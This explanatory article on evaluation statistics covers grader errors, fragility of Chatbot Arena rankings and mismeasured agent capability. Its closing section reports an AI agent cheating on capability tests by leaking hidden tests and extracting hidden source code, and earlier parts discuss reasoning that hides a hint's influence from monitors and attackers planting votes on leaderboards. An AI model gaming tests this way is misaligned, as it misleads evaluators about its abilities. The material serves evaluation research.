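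Comparison with human labels could also show that a classifier was poor. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, checked a language model that judged whether reasoning acknowledged a hint. It agreed with their own labels 80% of the time, but its precision was 36% and its sensitivity 31%. These figures imply that in every 100 answers, the judge and the people agreed on about 5 acknowledgements, the judge alone found another 9, and the people alone found another 11. A program that never found any would have agreed with the people on 84 of the 100. The judge's overall rate of acknowledgement was still close to the human one, 14% against 16%, because it wrongly found almost as many acknowledgements as it missed.

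However, people cannot determine from the text what happened inside the model. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) instructs annotators to judge whether the reasoning truthfully represents the model's internal process, and includes an "uncertain" label for cases they cannot decide. Even unanimous annotators could be wrong, because a false account of the reasoning can be convincing.

Experiments on the model can test whether its reasoning affects its answer, which annotators cannot see. Zaman and Srivastava took reasoning that a model had written under the influence of a hint but that did not mention the hint. They then gave the model this reasoning with the original question and no hint. When the hint had been a professor's opinion, the reasoning still made the hinted answer more likely in all the small models they tested, so it carried part of the hint's influence without mentioning it. For some models,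 more than half of the reasoning labelled unfaithful counted as faithful under another of their tests. However, a monitor reading such reasoning would still not learn about the hint.

Researchers must choose a definition of faithfulness that fits their purpose before they can count errors, as they must choose among the different harm policies behind guard benchmarks. They cannot settle this choice by collecting more human labels.

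### Reporting a range

Young recommends reporting the range of rates from several classifiers, here 69.7% to 82.6%, instead of a single rate. This range is much more informative than an ordinary confidence interval, because the 95% intervals around the pipeline's and Sonnet's rates are each less than two points wide, while the rates are 13 points apart.

A range also shows which conclusions depend on the classifier. Seed-1.6-Flash ranks last under all three, and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale is always first or second. Qwen3.5-27B ranks as the most faithful model only under the pipeline and the search patterns. These two results are not independent, because the patterns are part of the pipeline and any false match counts in both.

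But a narrow range does not mean that the labels are accurate. For grader hints, the pipeline and Sonnet label 543 of the 2,829 cases differently, yet their overall rates differ by only 2.9 points because most of these disagreements cancel out. Of the 2,829 cases, 70% have a faithful label from both classifiers and 89% have one from at least one classifier. If every label they agree on is correct, the true rate could be anywhere from 70% to 89%. The same calculation for all five hints gives a range of 63% to 90%, about twice as wide as the one Young recommends.

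Even the wider range is too narrow if the classifiers make the same mistakes. All three might miss a model that acknowledges the hint only indirectly, in which case every rate would be too low. They also label only the reasoning, and the choice of text can matter more than the choice of classifier. A keyword search in the companion study found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning traces but in only 28.6% of the final answers, which are often all that a user sees.

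### When the labels go into a statistical test

Researchers often use a classifier's labels to test a hypothesis, for instance that newer models acknowledge hints more often than older ones. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) measured how often labels from language models lead to wrong conclusions in such tests. Its 37 annotation tasks come from social science, not safety evaluations, and include recognising humour, hate speech and the economic views in party manifestos.

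Eighteen language models, the smallest with 1 billion parameters and the best known GPT-4o, labelled the texts using several prompts per task. The team then tested 2,361 hypotheses, each about a difference between two groups of texts. One example is whether Conservative manifestos in the UK contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. They tested each hypothesis on the human labels and again on each model's labels, with the usual significance threshold of 0.05. A model's labels could lead to a wrong conclusion in three ways:

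- **False positive:** the model's labels show a significant difference, but the human labels do not.
- **Miss:** the human labels show a significant difference, but the model's labels do not.
- **Reversal:** both show a significant difference, but in opposite directions.

The overall risk combines the three rates:

risk = (false positive rate + miss rate + reversal rate) / 2

Dividing by two gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without a difference in the human labels. For GPT-4o, the rates were 26.3%, 31.7% and 4.3%, which gives a risk of 31%. The risk rose to 50% for the smallest models. Baumann and colleagues describe these figures as the share of hypotheses with a wrong conclusion, which is exact only if half the hypotheses have a real difference. A program that always reported "no difference" would also have a risk of 50%, so the smallest models' labels were no better.

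Accurate labels reduced the risk but did not remove it. On one task, some labels with a weighted F1 score of 0.93 still had a risk of 50%. Weighted F1 averages each class's F1 score in proportion to the class's size, so if only 5% of the texts are positive, a program that labels everything negative also scores 0.93, even though its labels cannot be used to detect any difference between groups.

If a model makes different errors in the two groups, it can also create a difference that doesn't exist, even if the labels are good on both classes. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 texts in each group are positive, and that a model labels 95% of each group correctly. It makes 40 false positives and 10 false negatives in the first group, and 10 false positives and 40 false negatives in the second. It therefore labels 230 texts positive in the first group and 170 in the second. A difference that large would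 arise by chance less than once in 1,000 tests, yet both groups have the same number of positives.

Errors that are equally common in both groups cause misses instead, because they shrink the difference between the groups. Results near the significance threshold were the least reliable. Where the human labels gave a p-value just above 0.05, the false positive rate approached 70%.

Being able to choose among models and prompts makes the problem worse. For 94.4% of the hypotheses with no difference in the human labels, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant difference. A researcher could therefore find a difference for almost any of these hypotheses by trying enough combinations and reporting only one. Baumann and colleagues recommend choosing the combinations in advance and reporting the results for all of them, which is the same remedy as Young's range.

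### Corrections compared with human labels alone

Baumann and colleagues also tested whether a limited number of human labels could prevent wrong conclusions. With 100 human labels and no model labels, the false positive rate was about 10%. When they added uncorrected model labels for the remaining texts, the rate rose to 30–38%.

They also tried two statistical corrections that remove bias in much the same way as prediction-powered inference. The better of the two reduced false positives to about the intended 5% with as few as 100 human labels. But the corrections raised the rate of misses and reversals by up to 60 percentage points compared with uncorrected labels. Removing the bias made the estimates less certain, so many real differences were no longer significant.

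With 1,000 human labels, using only those labels gave the lowest overall risk of any method, about 20%. Most of the remaining errors were presumably misses, because 1,000 texts contain less information than a full dataset. Model labels helped only when there were very few human labels. This fits the MLCommons example, where a poor grader added almost nothing to 200 human labels.

The comparison favours human labels, though. The team drew them from the same set that defined the correct conclusions, after removing texts on which annotators disagreed, so the human labels contained no errors by construction. New annotators would make some mistakes and have to label the ambiguous texts too. Safety researchers should also not apply the 31% figure to their own evaluations, because the labels, the models and the sizes of the differences differ.

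### Estimating grader effects and model differences together

Researchers who have labels from several graders can analyse them together instead of testing each set separately. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, propose a regression for this purpose. They work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems. A simple version for two graders, two models and yes-or-no labels is:

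log-odds of a positive label = β₀ + β₁ × grader + β₂ × model + β₃ × grader × model

The log-odds of a rate p are ln(p / (1 − p)), which is 0 for a rate of 50% and positive for higher rates. The variable "grader" is +1 for one grader and −1 for the other, and "model" works the same way. Young's data offer a real example. Let "grader" be +1 for the pipeline and −1 for Sonnet, and let "model" be +1 for Qwen3.5-27B and −1 for OLMo-3.1-32B. A positive label is "faithful". The four published rates then give these values:

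- **β₀ = 1.91** is the average log-odds over the four combinations of grader and model.
- **β₁ = 0.81** is the grader effect. It is positive because the pipeline is more generous than Sonnet on average.
- **β₂ = 0.72** is the model effect. It is positive because Qwen has the higher rate when the two graders count equally.
- **β₃ = 1.06** is the interaction, which detects a grader that favours one model. It is positive because the pipeline is more generous to Qwen than to OLMo, relative to Sonnet.

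The difference between the models is 2 × (β₂ + β₃) = 3.56 under the pipeline and 2 × (β₂ − β₃) = −0.68 under Sonnet. The two graders rank the models in opposite orders because β₃ is larger than β₂. If β₃ were 0, the graders would differ only in overall leniency and would always rank the models in the same order.

The same regression can compare an automated grader with people. Suppose people label 40% of the answers from each of two models unsafe, while the grader labels 30% of the first model's answers unsafe and 50% of the second's. The grader effect is almost 0, since the grader is about as strict as people on average. Only the interaction shows that the grader is less strict than people on the first model and stricter on the second.

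Dubois and colleagues use a Bayesian version of the regression, which starts with an assumption about plausible values for each coefficient, usually that it is near 0, and updates it with the data. This gives a credible interval, a range that contains the coefficient with, say, 95% probability. With few labels, the interval for β₃ will be wide and may include 0 even when the grader has a strong favourite. They suggest concluding that an effect is negligible only if the whole interval lies within a narrow band around 0, for example −0.18 to 0.18 on the log-odds scale.

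Their full version replaces the single product with a separate coefficient for each pair of grader and model, and handles scores from 1 to 10 as well as yes-or-no labels. It can also include answer length or question difficulty. With many graders, it can treat people and automated graders as two groups and estimate both the average difference between the groups and how much individual graders deviate from that average.

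The regression can also separate consistent differences in strictness from random disagreement, whereas statistics such as kappa combine the two. In one example, the graders agreed less than chance would predict, but agreement rose substantially once Dubois and colleagues removed each grader's average strictness. All their examples use simulated data, so they demonstrate the method but don't show how biased real graders are.

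An interaction can appear even when a grader has the same error rates on both models. Suppose a grader has a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 10% on two models whose true unsafe rates are 50% and 10%. It reports 50% for the first model and 18% for the second. Compared with accurate human labels, β₃ is −0.17, which looks like bias in favour of the first model. The interaction arises because the second model gives more safe answers, so more of its answers can be wrongly marked unsafe. Testing for bias therefore requires measuring the grader's error rates on each model.

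## Chatbot Arena: how few votes change the top model

Chatbot Arena is a public website that ranks language models by visitors' votes. A visitor enters a prompt, receives answers from two unnamed models, and votes for the better answer or declares a tie. The ranking measures preference, not safety, and a model may lose votes for refusing a harmful request. The site is relevant to safety evaluations because statisticians have used its votes to calculate how few labels, out of tens of thousands, can change a published result.

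For two classifiers scored on the same prompts, a simple count gives the smallest number of wrong labels that could reverse their order. On Chatbot Arena, every model's score depends on all the votes, so finding the equivalent number of votes requires a search. The idea behind the search comes from medical statistics.

### The fragility index

Many clinical trials compare two groups of patients on an outcome that either happens or does not. Researchers usually call the difference significant if its p-value is below 0.05. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the treatment had no effect. The fragility index, which Walsh and colleagues proposed in 2014, is the smallest number of patients whose outcomes would have to change to change whether the difference is significant.

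*Fragility Measures for Typical Cases* (Alexander, Baer and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a simulated trial in which 20 of 400 treated patients and 15 of 400 control patients have some medical event. The p-value is 0.49, so the difference is not significant. If seven of the 15 control patients had not had the event, the counts would be 20 and 8, and the p-value would be 0.03. The paper writes the index as −7 because these seven changes create significance, and it uses positive numbers for changes that remove it.

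Critics object that the index largely restates the p-value. With this sign convention, the index is positive exactly when the p-value is below 0.05, so requiring an index of at least 3 in effect requires a lower p-value. *Paediatric surgical trials, their fragility index* cites a description of the index as a "repackaged" p-value and reports a strong inverse correlation between the two. In *The Fragility Index of Randomized Controlled Trials for Preterm Neonates*, the correlation across 66 trials was −0.857. The correlation was weaker across 123 cancer trials in *The fragility index*, at −0.367, but that figure measures how well a straight line fits the data, and the relationship is probably curved.

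The index and the p-value differ more when datasets differ in size. On the benchmark of 10,000 prompts, classifier A leads classifier B by 700 to 500, and the p-value is below one in ten million. Yet changing fewer than 70 labels, or 0.7% of the benchmark, would make the difference insignificant.

Researchers can also compare the fragility index with the number of doubtful outcomes, which they cannot do with a p-value. In 42.4% of the neonatal trials, the number of patients lost to follow-up was higher than the index, so the missing outcomes alone could have changed the conclusion. For a benchmark, researchers can compare the index with the number of labels that an audit suggests are wrong.

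Alexander and colleagues object instead that the patients behind the index can be unusual. In their example, the index is 7, and all seven patients come from the 15 control patients who had the event, who make up only 1.9% of the trial. They propose a "stochastic" fragility index, the smallest number k for which more than half of all possible groups of k patients could reverse the significance. For the same trial it is about 18, because a typical group contains few control patients with events and many patients whose outcomes would make no difference.

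### Scores from the Bradley–Terry model

Chatbot Arena calculates its scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a method from 1952 for ranking competitors from the results of their matches. Each language model has one score, and the difference between two scores gives the chance of winning:

probability that A beats B = σ(score of A − score of B)

σ is the logistic function, as in the Rasch model for test questions, with an opponent in place of the question. A lead of 1 gives a 73% chance of winning. The fitting program chooses the scores that make the recorded votes most probable. It counts each win or loss twice and treats a tie as one win and one loss.

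Two models' scores depend on their votes against all their opponents, not only against each other. Suppose model F has beaten a weak model in 96 of 100 votes, and model S has beaten the same weak model in 95 of 100. F and S have never been compared directly. If the weak model's score is 0, F's is ln(96/4) = 3.18 and S's is ln(95/5) = 2.94, so F leads by 0.23.

Each of S's five losses affects its score far more than each of its 95 wins. Removing one loss raises the score by 0.22, while removing one win lowers it by 0.01. Under the Bradley–Terry model, S is likely to win such matches, so another win adds little information and a loss changes the estimate considerably. Removing two losses leaves S with 95 wins in 98 votes and a score of 3.46, which puts it ahead of F.

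### Searching for the most influential votes

On a real leaderboard, trying every possible set of votes would take far too long. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, use a shortcut from statistics. They give every vote a weight of 1, so that removing a vote means setting its weight to 0, and calculate how fast the gap between two models changes as each weight changes. This rate gives a first-order estimate of the effect of removing the vote:

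change in gap ≈ (predicted probability − outcome) × dᵀH⁻¹x

The outcome is 1 if the first model in the vote won and 0 if it lost, so the term in brackets is large when the result was surprising. The rest of the formula measures how strongly this pairing affects the gap. The vector x contains 1 for the first model, −1 for the second and 0 for all others, while d contains 1 for the leader, −1 for the challenger and 0 for all others. The matrix H is the sum of p(1 − p)xxᵀ over all votes, where p is the predicted probability, and grows as the votes provide more information. For one of S's losses, the formula gives a change of −0.95 / (100 × 0.95 × 0.05), or −0.20, close to the true −0.22.

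The full search has five steps:

1. Fit the Bradley–Terry model to all the votes.
2. Take the leader and its closest challenger, and estimate how much each vote's removal would change the gap between them.
3. Select the votes whose removal would help the challenger most, up to a chosen limit such as 1% of the data.
4. Remove these votes and fit the model again from scratch.
5. If the challenger is now ahead, report the reversal. Otherwise, try the next closest challenger.

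The search tests whether the top five can change by pairing each model in the top five with each lower-ranked model. With about 50,000 votes, checking both the top place and the top five took less than three minutes on a personal computer.

A reversal found this way is certain, because the estimates only decide which votes to remove, and the new fit in step 4 shows whether the order changes. If the search finds no reversal, a small set of votes that would reverse the order may still exist. The estimates add up the separate effects of the votes, and their joint effect can be larger. For example, removing two of S's losses has an estimated effect of 0.40 and a true effect of 0.51. In more complicated data, some votes matter only in combination, which statisticians call masking, so the search may not select them. Because the search can miss smaller sets, the number of votes it reports is an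 upper limit on the smallest number that would reverse the order.

### Two votes out of 57,477

Huang and colleagues applied the search to 57,477 human votes that Chatbot Arena had released for research, from a time when two preview versions of GPT-4 held the top places. Removing two votes, or 0.003%, changed which of them came first. Removing three votes changed the top five, and removing one changed the top ten.

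Both decisive votes were surprising losses by GPT-4-0125-preview to much weaker models, Vicuna-13b and StripedHyena-Nous-7B. In one, the user asked how to write Python classes that others could install. In the other, the user asked for ambitious C++ projects for a student's CV. GPT-5.1, prompted to compare the answers, predicted that a typical user would clearly prefer GPT-4's in both cases. The paper is inconsistent about which preview originally led, but it must have been GPT-4-1106-preview, because removing GPT-4-0125-preview's losses can only raise that model's score.

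The two votes may be honest preferences rather than annotation errors, because Chatbot Arena doesn't define a better answer for its voters, and some may prefer a shorter or simpler one. The search also tends to pick out votes that look wrong, because surprising results have the most influence. Inspecting only these votes and deleting the odd ones would help the challenger, just as developers help their own guard model when they recheck only its failures. A fair audit would also inspect the leader's surprising losses.

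Random removal had much less effect. Huang and colleagues removed a random 1% of the votes, about 575, in each of 100 trials. The same model stayed first in 77 of them.

But 23 changes in 100 is still a lot, because removing 1% of the data at random typically shifts a gap by only about a tenth of its standard error. For the order to reverse that often, the gap between the two previews must have been less than a tenth of its standard error, so they were practically tied. The two-vote result therefore partly restates statistical uncertainty, as critics say of the fragility index. A reader who saw both models' confidence intervals would already have known not to rely on their order.

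Chatbot Arena also publishes a ranking that accounts for this uncertainty. A model's rank is one plus the number of models whose confidence intervals lie entirely above its own, so several models can share first place. Changing the set of models in first place took 29 votes, or 0.05%. This result is more informative than the two-vote result because the ranking already allows for chance.

### Other arenas and MT-bench

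Huang and colleagues ran the same test on several other sets of votes. Three come from specialised arenas for image questions, web development and search. They also tested votes from MT-bench, which compares only six models on 80 carefully written questions. Chatbot Arena and MT-bench each have one set of votes from people and another from language models.

| Dataset | Voters | Votes removed to change the top model | All votes | Share |
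|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | People | 2 | 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Chatbot Arena | Language models | 9 | 49,938 | 0.02% |
| Vision Arena | People | 28 | 29,845 | 0.09% |
| WebDev Arena | People | 18 | 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | People | 61 | 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | Language models | 40 | 2,400 | 1.67% |
| MT-bench | People | 92 | 3,355 | 2.74% |

Huang and colleagues think MT-bench is more robust because of its expert voters, who were mostly graduate students, and its carefully designed questions. The experts cannot be the main reason, since MT-bench was also much more robust than any arena when language models voted. The questions may have helped, but so may the choice of models, because six models of different strengths can be further apart than the leaders among 64.

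The number of votes needed to change the top model depends on the size of its lead. When Huang and colleagues removed every vote involving the second-placed model on Chatbot Arena, which left the leader further ahead of its nearest rival, changing the top model took 38 votes instead of two. The same pattern appears in sports, where changing the top team in a ranking of 50 basketball teams took 17 of 109,892 games. Huang and colleagues suggest that the best teams are about equally good.

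The percentages also depend on the share of votes that involve the leading models. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) reports that the most influential model took part in 30% of the votes on MT-bench but only 6% of those on Chatbot Arena. Votes between two weak models add to Chatbot Arena's total but have little effect on which model ranks first, so the decisive votes make up a smaller share.

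Rankings based on human votes were not consistently more or less fragile than rankings based on language models' votes. With human votes, the top place was more fragile on Chatbot Arena but less fragile on MT-bench. On Chatbot Arena, however, altering the top three took more human votes (29) than model votes (24). These numbers mostly reflect how close the models just above and below a cutoff are, and neither kind of voter consistently produced larger gaps. The comparison does not show which kind of vote is more accurate, since a language model that always preferred longer answers could produce a very stable but inaccurate ranking.

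### Removing, flipping and adding votes

Removing a vote corresponds to an auditor deleting a bad label, and flipping a vote, so that the loser becomes the winner, corresponds to an auditor correcting one. Oyarhoseini and colleagues compared both with adding new votes, which is how someone would manipulate a public leaderboard. For each method, the table shows the smallest number of votes their search found that changed the top model. For added votes, the search could choose both the pair of models and the winner.

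| Dataset | Removed | Flipped | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, people | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| Chatbot Arena, language models | 9 | 6 | 21 |
| Vision Arena | 50 | 25 | None found |
| WebDev Arena | 179 | 12 | None found |
| MT-bench, people | 92 | 46 | None found |

Flipping votes needs the fewest changes because each flip removes one result and adds the opposite one. On MT-bench, flipping took exactly half as many changes as removal. The ratio is similar in a simple tally, where correcting labels reverses the result with about half as many changes as deleting items. "None found" means that the search found no reversal with changes numbering up to 5% of existing votes. Oyarhoseini and colleagues call these cases "robust", which is too strong because the search could have missed a reversal.

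Their results illustrate this. To change the top model, they had to remove five votes on Chatbot Arena and 179 on WebDev Arena, while Huang and colleagues had to remove two and 18. Both teams' removals did change the top model, so the smaller number is the better estimate of the minimum in each case.

The ranking as a whole is much more stable than the top place. Flipping 30 well-chosen votes changed the order of only about 15 of the 2,016 pairs formed by Chatbot Arena's 64 models (Kendall's tau between the old and new rankings was about 0.985). Removing 30 well-chosen votes changed about six pairs, and 30 random changes of any kind hardly moved the ranking.

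Oyarhoseini and colleagues also applied a stricter test at one boundary in each ranking, counting a reversal only if the new leader's confidence interval lay entirely above the old leader's. At the boundary between 22nd and 23rd place on Chatbot Arena, the number of flips needed rose from 1 to 12 and the number of removals from 2 to 19.

They report that the stricter test needs 13 times as many changes on average. Their published counts give about that average for flips but about 32 times for removals, mainly because the number of removals needed on WebDev Arena rose from 3 to 342. The ratios are so large partly because most of these pairs were nearly tied, so a few changes were enough to reverse their order. On MT-bench, where reversing the order took 7 flips, the stricter test needed 33, less than five times as many.

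Even so, 12 flips are only 0.02% of Chatbot Arena's votes, so a significant difference in either direction can depend on very few votes. The stricter test counts the changes needed to establish the opposite result, while the fragility index counts those needed to remove significance.

### Assumed error budgets

The searches above find how few changes would reverse a result. Researchers can also set an error budget, which is the largest share of labels that might be wrong, and calculate the best and worst that the true result could be with that many errors.

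For a simple percentage, the calculation needs no search. If k of n labels are positive and at most b labels are wrong, the true number of positives lies between k − b and k + b, within the limits of 0 and n. The difference between two groups is smallest when the group with the higher rate has its lowest possible value and the other group has its highest, and largest when these are reversed.

In *What Do We Expect from LLMs?*, Wang (2026) used this method to check trends in benchmark design. Wang used a language model, GLM-5.3-Flash, to read thousands of papers that introduced benchmarks and label each benchmark's design features, such as whether a language model graded the answers. Wang then compared papers from January to August 2024 with those from the same months of 2026.

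The share of papers that used a language model as grader rose from 25.8% in 2024 (433 of 1,681) to 40.3% in 2026 (2,309 of 5,734). If up to 5% of each year's labels are wrong, there are at most 84 errors in 2024 and 286 in 2026. In the worst case for the trend, the 2024 errors are all papers that were missed and the 2026 errors are all papers that were wrongly counted. The true figures would then be 517 papers (30.8%) and 2,023 papers (35.3%), an increase of 4.5 points instead of 14.5.

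| Feature of the benchmark | Change in percentage points | Range with a 5% budget | Budget that removes the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests agents that use tools | +19.3 | +9.3 to +29.3 | 9.6% |
| Lets the system interact with its environment | +18.7 | +8.7 to +28.6 | 9.3% |
| Uses a language model as grader | +14.5 | +4.5 to +24.5 | 7.3% |
| Grades by running code or checking the environment | +11.6 | +1.6 to +21.5 | 5.8% |
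| Uses English only | +3.0 | −6.9 to +13.0 | 1.5% |
| Contains material written by a model | +1.8 | −8.2 to +11.8 | 0.9% |
| Has a fixed set of tasks | −0.8 | −10.0 to +9.2 | 0.4% |

With a budget of 5%, the four largest increases remain increases, but the three smaller changes could be increases or decreases. The last column, calculated from Wang's figures, shows half of each change because the worst case applies the budget once in each group. It serves the same purpose as a fragility index expressed as a share of the labels.

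Wang assumed the 5% error rate without measuring it. He reviewed 100 of the included papers and found that 99 belonged in the study, but he did not estimate how often the labels for design features were wrong. If the error rate were 10%, even the largest increase could be due to labeling errors, and several of the graders and datasets described earlier had error rates above 10%.

The worst case is also pessimistic, because it requires the labelling model to miss a feature in the 2024 group and falsely detect it in the 2026 group. The same model labelled both groups with the same instructions, so many of its errors probably ran in the same direction and partly cancelled out in the comparison. Researchers who know that errors run in one direction can use a narrower range. For example, if a grader never misses a harmful answer, the unsafe rate it reports can be too high but not too low.

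### When the worst case is likely

Random annotation errors are unlikely to change most of Chatbot Arena's ranking, because they would rarely fall on exactly the votes that matter. In fact, 30 random changes barely affected it. But random errors could reverse a lead that is already close to zero, since many different combinations of errors would do so, not only changes to the two votes that the search found. A rough calculation suggests that if 5% of the votes were flipped at random, the two GPT-4 previews would change places in about 40% of trials.

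Systematic errors can affect a larger gap, even if they aren't aimed at any model. Suppose a tenth of voters choose at random. A model that truly wins 95% of its votes against a weak opponent will win only 90.5%, which lowers its lead over that opponent from 2.9 to 2.3 in log-odds. A model that wins half its votes against an equal opponent will still win half. Careless voting can therefore hurt one of two equally good models more than the other if that model has faced more weak opponents. Huang and colleagues cite a study by Wenting Zhao and colleagues in which replacing 10% of the votes with random ones moved two models by up to five ranks.

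Systematic errors also tend to occur in groups, for example when the labels for a whole subject follow a bad rule. Oh (2026), in *Position*, uses a test suited to such errors. Oh counts how many whole datasets or subjects researchers would have to remove from a benchmark to reverse the order of two models, and treats a result as fragile if 20% or fewer are enough. Oh also tests the size of the lead and how many datasets the leader wins. On ten public benchmarks, more than half of the comparisons between top models failed at least one of the three tests. On MMLU, failures were most common among the ten best models.

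The worst case matters most when manipulation is deliberate, because an attacker can choose the votes. Huang and colleagues cite experiments by Rui Min and colleagues in which a few hundred false votes among 1.7 million significantly changed the top of Chatbot Arena's ranking. Other researchers found that an attacker can recognise which model wrote an anonymous answer and vote accordingly. With the method of Min and colleagues, an attacker needs about 92 votes on average to move a chosen model into or out of the top ranks. Oyarhoseini and colleagues reduced that average to about 74. These were simulations on released votes, without the login requirements and limits on repeated voting that a website can impose.

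### Applying the test to safety rankings

Barrios and Barrios applied this kind of test to a safety benchmark, MSSBench, by reversing the labels of well-chosen pairs. However, the result they tested was about how well models order scenes, not which model is safest.

In Choi and colleagues' jailbreak benchmark, the attack success rates of GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3.1-Pro differed by 3.7 points, or about 167 of the 4,500 answers from each model. If the grader was wrong on 1.9% of each model's answers, and all the errors favoured Gemini, the true order would be the reverse. That error rate is far below the 17% of checked answers on which the grader and people disagreed. Reversing the order of the two models furthest apart, Claude-4.5-Sonnet and Mistral-Large-3, would take such errors on 48% of each model's answers.

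The search for influential votes would work unchanged on a leaderboard where people vote for the less harmful of two answers. Developers also train reward models on such votes, commonly using the Bradley–Terry formula. But a reward model is a neural network, so confirming a reversal would require retraining it without the selected votes, which takes far more computation than refitting 64 scores. Without retraining, the reversal would be only an estimate.

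## Agent tests: runs that cheat and test suites that are wrong

In tests of AI agents, a few runs can determine how dangerous a model appears, just as a few votes can determine which model ranks first on Chatbot Arena. An agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, for example by editing files and running commands. The response label records whether the whole run succeeded or failed, and the grader is often a test suite, a program that checks the finished work. Developers and outside testers use these labels to judge whether a model could, for instance, carry out AI research without human help. Here, "positive" means that the agent completed the task, so a grader's false negatives make a model look less capable, and therefore safer, than it is.

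### Fitting a time horizon

In June 2026, METR, a nonprofit research group that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, tried to estimate the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). This is the length of software task that the model completes half the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that length here means the time a person would need, not how long the model can keep working. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that the model attempted more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a whole day.

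METR turns the successes and failures into a horizon by fitting a curve:

probability of success = σ(β × (log₂ horizon − log₂ task length))

This is close to the Rasch model for test questions, with the logarithm of the horizon as the ability and the logarithm of the task length as the difficulty. The parameter β sets how steeply the probability of success falls each time the task length doubles. The fitting program finds the horizon and β that make the observed verdicts most probable. For a task exactly as long as the horizon, the term in brackets is 0 and the probability of success is 50%.

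Suppose an agent succeeds on 90 of 100 one-hour tasks and also attempts ten 16-hour tasks. It solves four of the ten honestly, fails three and cheats on three. With only two task lengths, the curve passes exactly through both success rates, and the horizon depends on what the evaluators do with the three cheating runs:

| Cheating runs | Success on 16-hour tasks | Horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 4 of 10 | 10 hours |
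| Discarded | 4 of 7 | 24 hours |
| Count as successes | 7 of 10 | 91 hours |

Three labels out of 110 change the horizon by a factor of nine. By contrast, one more success on the one-hour tasks would raise the lowest estimate only from 10.4 to 10.6 hours. The long tasks have so much weight because there are few of them and the agent's success rate on them largely determines where the curve crosses 50%. The 91-hour estimate is also far longer than any task in the example, so it depends on the curve keeping its shape at untested lengths.

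### Three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the evaluation environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software, and published three estimates:

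| Cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none published |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. According to Transformer, 11.3 hours puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, so the treatment of cheating also affects how the model compares with its rivals. The interval for the standard method excludes the other two estimates because it is calculated using only METR's treatment of cheating.

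Counting a cheating run as a failure assumes the model could not have solved the task within the rules, and counting it as a success assumes it could. Discarding the run assumes that the tasks on which the model cheated were no harder for it than others of the same length. Discarding such runs also left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, which is why the upper end of that interval exceeds five working years.

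Choosing between these treatments is a matter of definition, as with the faithfulness classifiers, but failing to detect cheating is an annotation error. An undetected cheat counts as an ordinary success, so even the estimate of 11.3 hours may be too high. METR adds that the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so a second evaluation of the same model could require a different number of decisions about how to treat cheating runs.

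METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement, but it still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol's software and research abilities were not significantly beyond those of the best existing models. It also judged that the model would not enable fully automated AI research and did not reach the "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for tracking dangerous capabilities.

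The labelling problem did not undermine that conclusion, which METR based instead on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The conclusion is therefore weaker than one based on METR's own measurements, because the company under evaluation supplied the scores and a trend cannot show whether a particular model departs from it. OpenAI also had to approve the post before publication, although METR states that it changed no conclusions as a result.

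A usable horizon can support such a judgement more directly. METR estimated a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an earlier OpenAI model, with a range from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. Even the top of that range is less than a working day, and METR cited it in judging the model a low-risk improvement on its predecessors. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the standard method gives a range that extends to a full working week.

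### SWE-bench and its test suites

METR had to decide how to score runs in which it detected cheating. In SWE-bench, a benchmark of real programming tasks, the problem is with the tests used to judge whether an honest solution is correct. Each task comes from an issue (a bug report or change request) in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The agent receives the text of the issue and the project's code from before the developers' fix. Its solution must pass two groups of tests that the agent cannot see. Tests in the first group failed before the developers' fix and passed afterwards. Those in the second group passed both before and after, and are used to check that the solution hasn't broken anything else.

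The developers wrote these tests to check their own fix, not every valid one. In one task, the issue reports that the scikit-learn library ignores a setting called "copy". The tests require the program to display a warning with the exact wording the developers agreed on in a discussion the agent cannot read. An agent that made the setting work but did not display that warning would fail the tests.

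According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), the ability to complete software tasks without help was a key component of the "Medium" risk level for model autonomy in its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI tracked this ability with several evaluations, including SWE-bench, and underestimated it because some SWE-bench tests rejected valid solutions.

To remove such tasks, OpenAI hired 93 software developers to review 1,699 of them. Three developers rated each task from 0 to 3 for how vague the issue was and how likely the tests were to reject valid solutions. OpenAI used the most severe of the three ratings and removed every task with a 2 or a 3, along with tasks that had other major problems. The developers flagged 61.1% of the tasks for unfair tests and 38.3% for vague descriptions, and OpenAI removed 68.3% in all. It then selected 500 of the remaining tasks, including as many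 difficult ones as possible, to form SWE-bench Verified.

GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on the new one. OpenAI found that scores also rose within each level of difficulty, so a larger share of easy tasks could explain only some of the gain. This supports OpenAI's view that the original benchmark underestimated agents' abilities.

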